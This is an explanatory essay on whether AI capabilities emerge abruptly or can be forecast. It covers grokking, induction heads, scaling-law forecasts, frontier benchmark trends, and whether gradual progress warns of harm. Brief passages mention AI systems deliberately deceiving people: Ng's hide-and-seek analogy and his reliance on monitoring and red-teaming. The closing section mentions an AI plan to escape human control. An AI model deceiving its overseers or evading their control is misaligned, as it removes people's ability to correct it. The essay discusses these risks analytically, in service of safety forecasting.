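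As with exact match, a single bad token spoils an answer, but this score has no cut-off, so a small change in the losses can change it only slightly. The copies still fell into two groups, although they had the same architecture and hyperparameters and differed only in their random seed.

This explains how average performance can rise smoothly while each single model jumps. Suppose that a failed copy scores 5 percent and a successful one 90 percent, and that larger networks succeed more often. (These numbers are invented.)

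| Network size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that succeed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Average score | 5% | 13.5% | 30.5% | 56% | 81.5% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no copy scores near 30 percent. A laboratory that trains one network per size will get either 5 or 90 percent each time, and will most likely see a jump between the third and fourth sizes. With other seeds, it might see the jump earlier or later, or see a success followed by a failure at the next size up. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their addition networks, where the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size while the average and the share of successful copies changed more gradually.

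A smooth average therefore doesn't prove that individual models improve smoothly. The finding is also evidence against the view that an ability becomes available at one fixed size. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the whole population. As they added layers, the successful group appeared suddenly at three, which they interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most copies succeeded only at a larger size. Between those two sizes the ability was possible but uncommon, so training several copies of a small network might have revealed it sooner than training one copy of a larger network.

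Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers instead took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the data, copies of the smaller model split into a group near 0 percent accuracy and a group at 25 percent or above. The split also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). Copies of the larger model all scored around chance or better on the same mixture.

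Random guessing yields 25 percent on MMLU, so a copy that scores near 0 is failing to produce valid answers. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether the copies have relearned the multiple-choice format, more than in what they know. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research that attributes jumps on MMLU in general to the format.

The bend at a loss of 2.2 might therefore also mark the point at which models master the format. But scores on RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues also used, improved from the start, even though it has a similar multiple-choice format with solved examples in the prompt. The format alone therefore does not account for the difference between RACE and MMLU. Du and colleagues think that MMLU is harder because it requires broader knowledge, but they did not test this explanation.

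In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. The rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so a network would score 100 percent if it always applied the correct rule and 0 percent if it always applied the other. Three-layer networks scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. These two groups of six-layer networks had learned different rules, which is closer to a difference in mechanism than a gap in accuracy would be. Adding training data that favoured the correct rule also made the average score jump from near 0 to 80 percent, so averages over many seeds are not always smooth either.

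### Grokking: a circuit that grows before the score does

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Researchers can train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Early in training, the network gets all the training sums right but does little better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The loss on the unseen sums, which is a continuous metric, also drops sharply, so the choice of metric does not explain the jump.

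Nanda and colleagues, whose work *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, analysed such a network after training and found that it had learned to add by trigonometry. The method treats each number as an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and any full turn drops out, just as twelve hours do on a clock. The identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

shows how a network can obtain the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the two separate ones.

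Once they knew the finished circuit, the researchers could return to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was already present. They did this with what they called progress measures, which are numbers calculated from the network's internals that change continuously while the circuit forms. The circuit had been growing gradually throughout the long plateau, when accuracy on unseen sums showed no sign of it. Accuracy rose sharply once the circuit had taken over from the memorised answers, and the network then lost the components that had stored those answers.

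Other researchers have explained why the network switches from memorising to calculating. The two methods compete during training, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favours whichever one can produce its answers with smaller parameters. This theory predicted two further effects that experiments then confirmed, including a reversal of grokking. Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the network's initial parameters. This evidence comes close to the standard for a new mechanism, because it includes an identified circuit and a theory that made successful predictions.

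A related task is parity, in which a network must learn whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, without being told which bits count. In the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak reports that the network's error and loss fall abruptly while its weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. He compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get steadily higher with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly.

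The comparison works because we know to measure the height. Barak points out that for many real tasks, especially those that require a chain of reasoning, people may not know how to break the task into predictable parts until they have solved it. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with their progress measures for modular addition, since they needed the finished circuit before they could track its growth.

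### Induction heads: an abrupt change in language models

Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that C comes next. In an ordinary transformer, a head in an earlier layer first gives each token a record of the token before it, and the induction head then uses these records to find the match and copy what followed.

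Olsson and colleagues studied how this circuit forms during the training of language models. They measured how much a model benefits from a long context:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is the model's loss on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model makes better use of earlier text. A difference between two losses has no pass/fail threshold, yet the score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which the induction heads formed. The model's overall loss showed only a small bump.

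Finding two changes at the same time does not prove that one caused the other, so the researchers altered the architecture to make each token automatically carry information about its predecessor, which allowed the circuit to form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Changing when the circuit could form therefore changed when the ability appeared. This is much better evidence that the circuit produced the ability than disabling the heads in a finished model, which would have shown only that the finished model needs them.

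This change showed fewer early signs than grokking. At early checkpoints, the models based their predictions on how common each token was and gained nothing when a pattern had appeared earlier. Singh and colleagues later found in controlled experiments that many individual heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and that the abrupt overall change comes from their combined effect. So there can be early signs, but a researcher would have to examine individual heads and know what pattern to look for.

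*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two other cases in which models changed internally before their performance improved. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared during a sharp drop in loss, before the models improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau, and rapid improvement followed.

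These cases show that researchers can, at least in principle, use a mechanism to predict an ability before it appears. But according to the review, nearly all such evidence comes from studying a mechanism after training has finished and then looking for its beginnings in old checkpoints. To build an early-warning system, researchers would have to choose the measure first and predict an ability they have not yet observed.

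### Do larger language models change in the same way?

Grokking experiments are a poor model of how developers train large language models. The networks train on a small, fixed set of examples many times, whereas 93.4 percent of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once. The weight decay and the amount of data also differ. The review finds no study showing that quantitative conclusions from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. Much the same doubt applies to Zhao and colleagues' addition networks.

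Another gap is that grokking, induction heads and the bend in MMLU all occurred during training, whereas the argument for a halt concerns larger models. This gap is smaller than it looks, partly because training a model for longer also uses more compute, so a legal limit on training compute would restrict long runs as well as large models. Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss through size or through more data. If that holds more widely, a larger model would cross a threshold after less data than a smaller one needs. Sudden changes within a run also matter in themselves, because they limit what tests of an intermediate checkpoint can show about the finished model.

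Some evidence comes from direct measurements of loss during ordinary language-model pretraining. Chang and colleagues, whose results the review summarises, tracked the loss on one million individual tokens through five training runs. On some tokens the loss rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across runs, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples by how their losses changed, and found that a model had learned some groups abruptly although its overall loss showed no corresponding sudden change.

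One theory makes this combination unsurprising. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, each of them all at once, and that

loss ≈ sum of pᵢ over the skills not yet learned

where pᵢ is how often skill i is needed. If the model learns common skills first and rare ones later, its loss can fall smoothly even though it learns every skill abruptly. The theory does not show that abrupt learning is in fact the rule.

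It is unclear how much chance matters in larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues, also cited in the review, compared language models trained from different seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. The split into two groups may be clearest when a network is barely large enough for a task, or when the test goes beyond its training data, as the addition test did. If so, we would expect chance to matter most for abilities at the edge of what current models can do.

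Frontier models also undergo post-training, which none of these experiments covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that reinforcement learning may produce its own transition, in which a model first learns to carry out single steps reliably and then starts to explore different plans. It proposes this as a mechanism to investigate and reports no measured threshold.

The case that genuine transitions occur is strong for small networks. Researchers have identified circuits, changed the conditions under which they form, and seen abrupt changes in loss as well as accuracy. For models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the case is reasonable but much weaker, since it depends mainly on three training runs and on two exam benchmarks scored with continuous metrics. For frontier models, it is inferred from smaller ones. To test it directly, a developer would have to train many copies at several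 sizes near the frontier and score them with continuous metrics, which no laboratory is likely to pay for. Du and colleagues themselves warn that larger models may have no new thresholds.

Opponents of a halt therefore can't dismiss every sudden ability as a product of scoring. But several of the real transitions developed gradually inside the model, and researchers could measure that development once they knew what to look for. To anticipate a new dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to identify the right measure before the ability appeared, and no one has yet shown how to do that for a large model.

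## Can a capability be forecast once it is measured well?

Sometimes it can. Researchers have predicted a larger model's score on a specific task from smaller models that could barely do it. The larger model usually had two to four times the compute of the smaller ones, and in one case a thousand times as much. The tasks all had known answers, and researchers nearly always made the prediction after the larger model already existed. Nobody has shown that these methods work for an ability that no one has thought to test.

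### Drawing a curve and making a forecast

Unlike the curves in the 2023 critique, a forecast must give a value for a model outside the data, and results from small models often barely constrain that value. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition where such models score near zero. The curve predicted a score close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12 percent.

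A forecaster must first name the task, because otherwise there is no score to extrapolate. Small models must also show some progress on the chosen metric. Finally, the trend among small models must continue in larger ones, which nobody can confirm from the small models alone.

Most researchers in this field test their methods by hiding the scores of existing large models. This is much cheaper than training a new model and is a reasonable test of a formula. But a researcher who can look up the scores may, even unintentionally, choose the formula, task or cut-off that happens to work. Publishing the forecast before training removes that possibility, but few researchers have done so.

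### Counting rare successes

Where the 2023 critique used extra questions to detect rare successes, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model attempt each problem until it had solved it once or twice, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If it produced r correct answers in K attempts, then

estimated success rate = r / K

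A model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt gets a rate of 0.0025 percent, where an ordinary test would record zero. Starting from the scaling law for loss, Hu and colleagues derived a curve for the success rate:

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. The formula has the same form as the exact-match formula in the 2023 critique. On this curve, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in model size. If that factor is one half, each increase replaces the success rate with its square root. So if the smallest model succeeds 0.001 percent of the time, the next three, each ten times larger than the last, will succeed about 0.3, 5.6 and 24 percent of the time. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each would probably record zero successes for the first two models.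 A researcher who sampled many attempts at each question could measure both models' success rates and predict the other two.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of the largest from the scores of those with up to 1.5 billion. They fitted curves both to the average over all questions and to each question separately.

| Task | Real score of the 2.4B model | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
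|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval), series 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Programming (HumanEval), series 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In the headline result, shown in the first row, the question-by-question forecast was off by only 0.05 percent of the real value. On Emoji Movie, in which the model must identify a film from emojis, the same method was off by 19 percent and the simpler method did better. An error of that size would hardly matter to someone planning safeguards. The forecast's short range is a bigger weakness, as the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit. That is about 2.6 times the compute, since the training data grew in proportion. Hu and colleagues describe their forecast as made "before training starts", although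 by their own account they trained both full series first.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the curve. On five of eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, the success rate rose smoothly but faster and faster as the models grew, more steeply than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, so they gave no usable estimate. The researchers fitted curves to these results afterwards and did not try to forecast them.

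Their proposed explanation is that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, each improving at its own rate. In the invented figures below, each mechanism follows their formula exactly.

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with mechanism A | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Success rate with mechanism B | 0% | 0.0003% | 1.8% | 28% |

In the two smallest models, nearly all the successes come from mechanism A. A researcher who measured both models perfectly would predict a success rate of 0.7 percent for the largest model, which succeeds 28 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues themselves note that a curve that fits the early improvement may stop applying once a stronger, unknown mechanism takes over.

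The evidence that this happened in their models is weak. They tested only 20 questions per task, and a formula with two mechanisms would tend to fit better anyway because it has more adjustable constants than a formula with one. They did rule out mathematically the alternative that a task requires several steps in sequence, each following the formula. In that case, the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, and growth slows instead of accelerating. The possibility of a second mechanism is still the best reason to doubt that precise measurement is enough to forecast a capability, because grokking networks do replace one mechanism with another.

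### Helping small models with a hard task

Researchers can also fine-tune small models, training them further on solved examples of a task until they score above zero, and use the results to predict how larger models would do without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier checkpoint, than models given a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they beat chance even earlier.

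They describe the score as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the loss in ordinary training, E is the loss at which the score leaves the floor, B is the floor and A is the slope. This is the same kind of threshold that Du and colleagues found. The bend moves with the number D of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and C to fine-tuned models. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict where the bend would lie without fine-tuning.

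They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the two larger models. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit to test how early the forecast would have worked. They could still predict the bend from models trained with less compute than it took to reach it: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the GSM8K word problems, 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure overstates how early the forecast works reliably, because a forecast that used somewhat later checkpoints failed.

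Loss falls so slowly with scale that an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that all three Llama 2 models failed almost completely. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly two to three in either direction. Their range for APPS was 250 to 500 billion parameters, and they had no larger Llama 2 model to check it against.

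If a developer quadruples compute with each new model, a forecast that reaches four times the current compute covers only the next model. Snell and colleagues say that high-stakes uses may need a much longer range, and they compare their result with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. OpenAI's forecast concerned tasks on which smaller models were already improving. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and accepted that some abilities remained unpredictable.

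The point at which an ability appears also depends on the training text. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, rose above chance on MMLU earlier than the first, and Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that order. A forecast for one training recipe won't necessarily hold for another. The researchers were less sure about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by combining many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may help them less. The method also has a drawback for dangerous abilities, because a developer would have to collect solved examples of the dangerous task and train models on them.

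Van Adrichem and colleagues obtained a much longer range by giving the models hints. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With enough help, even weak models solved some problems, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, their law is

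score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, the β terms are constants from the fit, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. (The version they used adds a floor and a ceiling.) Help and compute can then stand in for each other. Suppose that seeing a quarter of the solution is worth a tenfold increase in compute. If a small model solves half the problems with half of each solution in view, a model with 100 times the compute should solve half of them unaided.

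Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of models built with the same recipe at twelve levels of compute. On the GSM8K word problems, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5 and 2 percent without hints. Using scores with hints from models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of the 10²³-operation model to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the scores without hints missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

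This is the strongest result so far for forecasting an ability that small models appear to lack, but the conditions were favourable. The large Delphi model already existed, and it used about a third of the compute of the largest GPT-3. The best forecasts relied on a stronger model with access to the answers, and a developer at the frontier may not have a stronger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also needed several training runs at most levels of compute. With a single run at each level, the average error tripled from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which would make sense if chance affects when an ability appears. Their main results omit benchmarks on which no model in a family ever succeeded, so they are a weak test of whether the method would wrongly predict abilities that never appear. They did not test the method on safety evaluations, but they think someone should.

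A related method measures how well a model predicts expert solutions, without having it attempt the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) recorded, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They report extending accuracy curves over an 18-fold range of compute with roughly half the error of other methods. Like hints and fine-tuning, this method requires someone to have written down how to do the task.

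### Why accuracy drifts away from scale

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied forecasting with a larger team a year after their critique. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score to find where the link with scale weakens.

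The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could write next. Researchers then keep only the listed options and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest rescaled probability counts as the model's answer. The invented example below applies these steps to three successively larger models on one question with four options.

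| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row doubles exactly at each step. After rescaling, the improvement from the small model to the medium one disappears, because the wrong options also became more likely. Accuracy falls and then recovers. It falls because the medium model gives the correct option the same share as the small model does, but puts most of the rest on one wrong option, which becomes its answer. A forecaster who knew the top row exactly could not have predicted the bottom row without also knowing how each model would divide its probability among the wrong options.

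To see how often this happens, the researchers tested five model families on about a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial score had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That figure fell to 40 percent after the researchers rescaled the scores to the listed options, and fell further when they converted the resulting shares to accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

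The 2023 critique used the Brier score to remove jumps. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues complicated that critique by finding that switching to the Brier score does not recover the predictability lost in the rescaling, because the score also depends on the wrong options. A metric can therefore remove a jump from a graph without making performance at the next scale easier to predict.

Their evidence concerns correlations on single questions, and they did not forecast a benchmark's average score. Random errors on many questions would normally cancel out in an average. The researchers argue that these errors do not, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only when one of them is close to beating the correct answer. The argument is plausible, but they do not settle how large the effect is. They suggest forecasting each wrong option separately, and found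 that probabilities on wrong options tend to rise along with those on correct ones. But the scatter spans several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

Open-ended tasks such as programming have no wrong options to track, but loss can still fail to predict performance on them. Patel and colleagues tried to predict how 18 models from different families would rank on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Rankings by loss on general web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the actual rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings by their own measure, which is based on expert solutions, averaged 0.81. Du and colleagues had found that models with the same loss perform about equally well, but those models were all trained on the same data.

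*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the broadest check, re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved with falling loss along the regular curve that such forecasts assume. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

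Even a regular trend may hold only in one experimental setup. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one research group's data and followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups trained models on the same text. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to calculate the loss could also change which of two training datasets appeared better for a task. A developer therefore can't assume that a good curve from someone else's paper will apply to its own models.

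Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice, so the 39 percent figure does not estimate how many abilities could be forecast in principle. Some of the irregular tasks may only need better measurement. In one group's data, for instance, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The share of tasks that researchers could have predicted may therefore be higher than 39 percent, but it may also be lower, because fitting a regular curve in hindsight does not guarantee a good forecast.

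### From one generation of models to the next

The methods above predict what a larger model will do if its developers build it like the smaller ones. But developers keep changing how they train models, especially in post-training, the stage after text prediction when they teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), examines whether a forecast can stay accurate despite these changes.

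They collected scores for thousands of post-trained models whose weights are public. For each amount of initial training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, and called the resulting curve a capability boundary. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, in three successive tests running up to March 2025. If the boundary holds, about 98 percent of the new models should fall on or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the actual share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 percent.

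That test is easier to pass than it sounds. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so even a boundary drawn far too high would be within 2 points of the target. The researchers therefore used a second measure that also penalises distance from the boundary, and it was also stable on these benchmarks. But knowing the compute helped only moderately. Over all six benchmarks, their curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute. They also checked each curve only within the range of compute it had been fitted to. The result is evidence that a forecast can last for several months, but it doesn't test forecasts for models larger than any in the data.

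Mathematics did not follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models would have scored 3 percent on a set of hard competition problems at the start of their data and 94 percent by the end, in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate for the same size rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the gain may reflect longer training, which uses more compute without making the model larger. But models without post-training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and well below it in mathematics and instruction following, so post-training contributes much more to some abilities than to others.

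A forecast based on initial training compute therefore assumes that post-training will stay as good as it is now. If a new technique raises the boundary, models in the next period will exceed the old one more often than expected. The researchers can then draw a new boundary, but by then models with the new ability will already exist. A better technique can also give an existing model a new ability, with no increase in initial compute for a forecaster to notice.

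### The record at the frontier

Companies rarely publish the data needed to test these methods on their newest models, but several organisations track overall progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model in September 2026 should have scored about 166. According to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's new model scored 167.

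An earlier forecast from the same record would have been too low. Epoch found that progress after April 2024 was about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended that slower trend from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 would have expected about 153 in September 2026. The index is predictable until the pace changes, and it doesn't show which tasks the next model will be able to do.

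To predict when a model will reach a given level, a forecaster has to choose which past trend to extend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Its table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a length of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take five more doublings:

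| Trend since | Doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 32 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 21 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 months |

All three trends come from the same data, and the slowest estimate is more than twice the fastest. METR may not be able to tell which trend was right, because its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

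Expert judgement has not filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. For someone preparing safeguards, underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it.

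Scores on a single new benchmark can rise much faster than any index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the best AI score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 as 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In March, unaided scores would have provided almost nothing to extrapolate from, as with the Qwen models on AIME. Repeated sampling or hints might have revealed more, but a near-zero score was no sign that the ability was years away.

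The foundation published a second result for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, a score of 99.9 percent with different supporting software. That software used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays in the model's context during a long task. A forecast based on training compute could not distinguish between the two scores, because both came from the same model. A forecaster has to predict how people will use a model as well as how its developers will train it.

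### Known precursors and unnamed abilities

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is one of the few studies that fixed its prediction rules in advance. Howe trained small two-layer transformers from different seeds and tried to predict when in training induction heads would give each one the ability to copy patterns. Induction heads depend on a previous-token head, and the delay between that head forming and the ability appearing was about 15 percent of the run. Howe based a prediction rule on this delay, fixed it, and then applied it to new networks. The predicted interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

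Howe also tested the rule for false alarms on networks that could not acquire the ability. It raised none in the original language, but in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, it raised a false alarm in all 10 runs. Combining that signal with an early change in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms. The fixed delay also failed when the training settings changed, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which passed a smaller blind test.

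This single-author preprint studied very small networks, and public checkpoints of larger models could confirm only that the precursor appears before the ability. But unlike most of the other work, it made its predictions before the results were in, including for cases in which the ability never appeared. These predictions were possible because earlier researchers had already identified both the ability and its precursor.

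One premise of the argument for a halt is that nobody can predict when a given dangerous ability will appear. This is too strong as stated. If developers can name the ability, write a test with correct solutions and train a consistent family of smaller models, they have a reasonable chance of estimating the next model's score. They can also expect overall progress to stay near its recent trend for about a year, unless the pace changes again. They have much less reason to trust a predicted date for reaching a specific threshold, particularly when new post-training methods could bring that date forward. None of these methods would have helped anticipate the racially biased predictions that Ganguli and colleagues found, because nobody had thought to test for them.

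## Does gradual progress on a continuous metric give warning of harm?

Even if researchers find a continuous metric on which a dangerous ability improves steadily from one model to the next, they still need to know roughly where on that metric serious harm begins. They also need enough warning time to act. Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a dangerous capability and the point at which it can do serious harm.

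### Ng's case for optimism

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks there will be ample warning of any harm. In a 2024 newsletter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he starts from the 2023 critique and compares a metric such as exact match to a combination lock.

He then argues that AI has a history of gradual progress that outsiders mistook for sudden leaps. GPT-3 continued a gradual improvement in language models, which is why many researchers saw its promise long before ChatGPT made the technology famous. The public was surprised when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, but Go programs had been improving for years.

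Ng generalises from this to harmful abilities. A person's ability to do mathematics, to reason or to deceive grows gradually, and he expects the same of AI, although he warns that such analogies can mislead. He gives the example of a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to say that she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet, but Ng heard her whispering and the boy overacted. Ng is sure that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, we will see signs of it long beforehand, provided that developers keep monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). On that condition, he is confident of having "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

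Gradual growth is a good reason to expect weak forms of an ability before strong ones, but the interval between them may be short, and Ng doesn't estimate its length. In his AlphaGo example, progress at Go was gradual, yet most people were still surprised because they weren't following it. Many of those who would have to prepare for a dangerous ability, such as governments and hospitals, don't follow AI benchmarks either.

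Schaeffer had taken a similar view the year before, when he told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better but that he and his colleagues had no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". He also accepted that artificial general intelligence may have huge consequences for society, so he was claiming only that people would foresee such a system.

His co-author Brando Miranda was more cautious in an interview about *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. He advised people to work out which metric matters for their application, and to look for similar metrics that are less prone to jumps. To explain what emergence means in science generally, he gave the example of uranium, which can be made into a bomb only if there are enough atoms. The example also applies to safety, because the number of atoms can grow gradually while the danger begins at a definite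 amount. Physicists can calculate that amount beforehand, so they can tell from the number of atoms when danger is near, but someone who knew only that the pile was growing steadily could not.

### When only the complete result counts

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, replied to the critique in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He says that if you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38 and nothing else. 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thinks that giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's article on the critique expresses the opposite intuition, that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

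Wei says that a smoother metric, such as partial credit, would be very significant if it let researchers predict the pass-or-fail score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could when he wrote the post. The later experiments with hints and fine-tuning provide some evidence, at least for tasks that someone has already written down.

Wei also argues that benchmarks should measure the behaviour people care about, because researchers optimise for whatever the benchmark rewards. That is a good reason to judge a finished model by exact match, but not to ignore partial progress when looking for early signs of danger.

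Boaz Barak's objection on Windows on Theory is harder to answer. If people can't break a reasoning task into steps until they have solved it, researchers have no partial score to track before then. Barak concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

Many of the harms that worry people are all-or-nothing. A weapon with one essential part missing doesn't work, and a plan to escape human control fails if someone notices it in time. For such harms, a pass-or-fail metric measures the danger itself, and a continuous metric is useful only for predicting when it will arrive.

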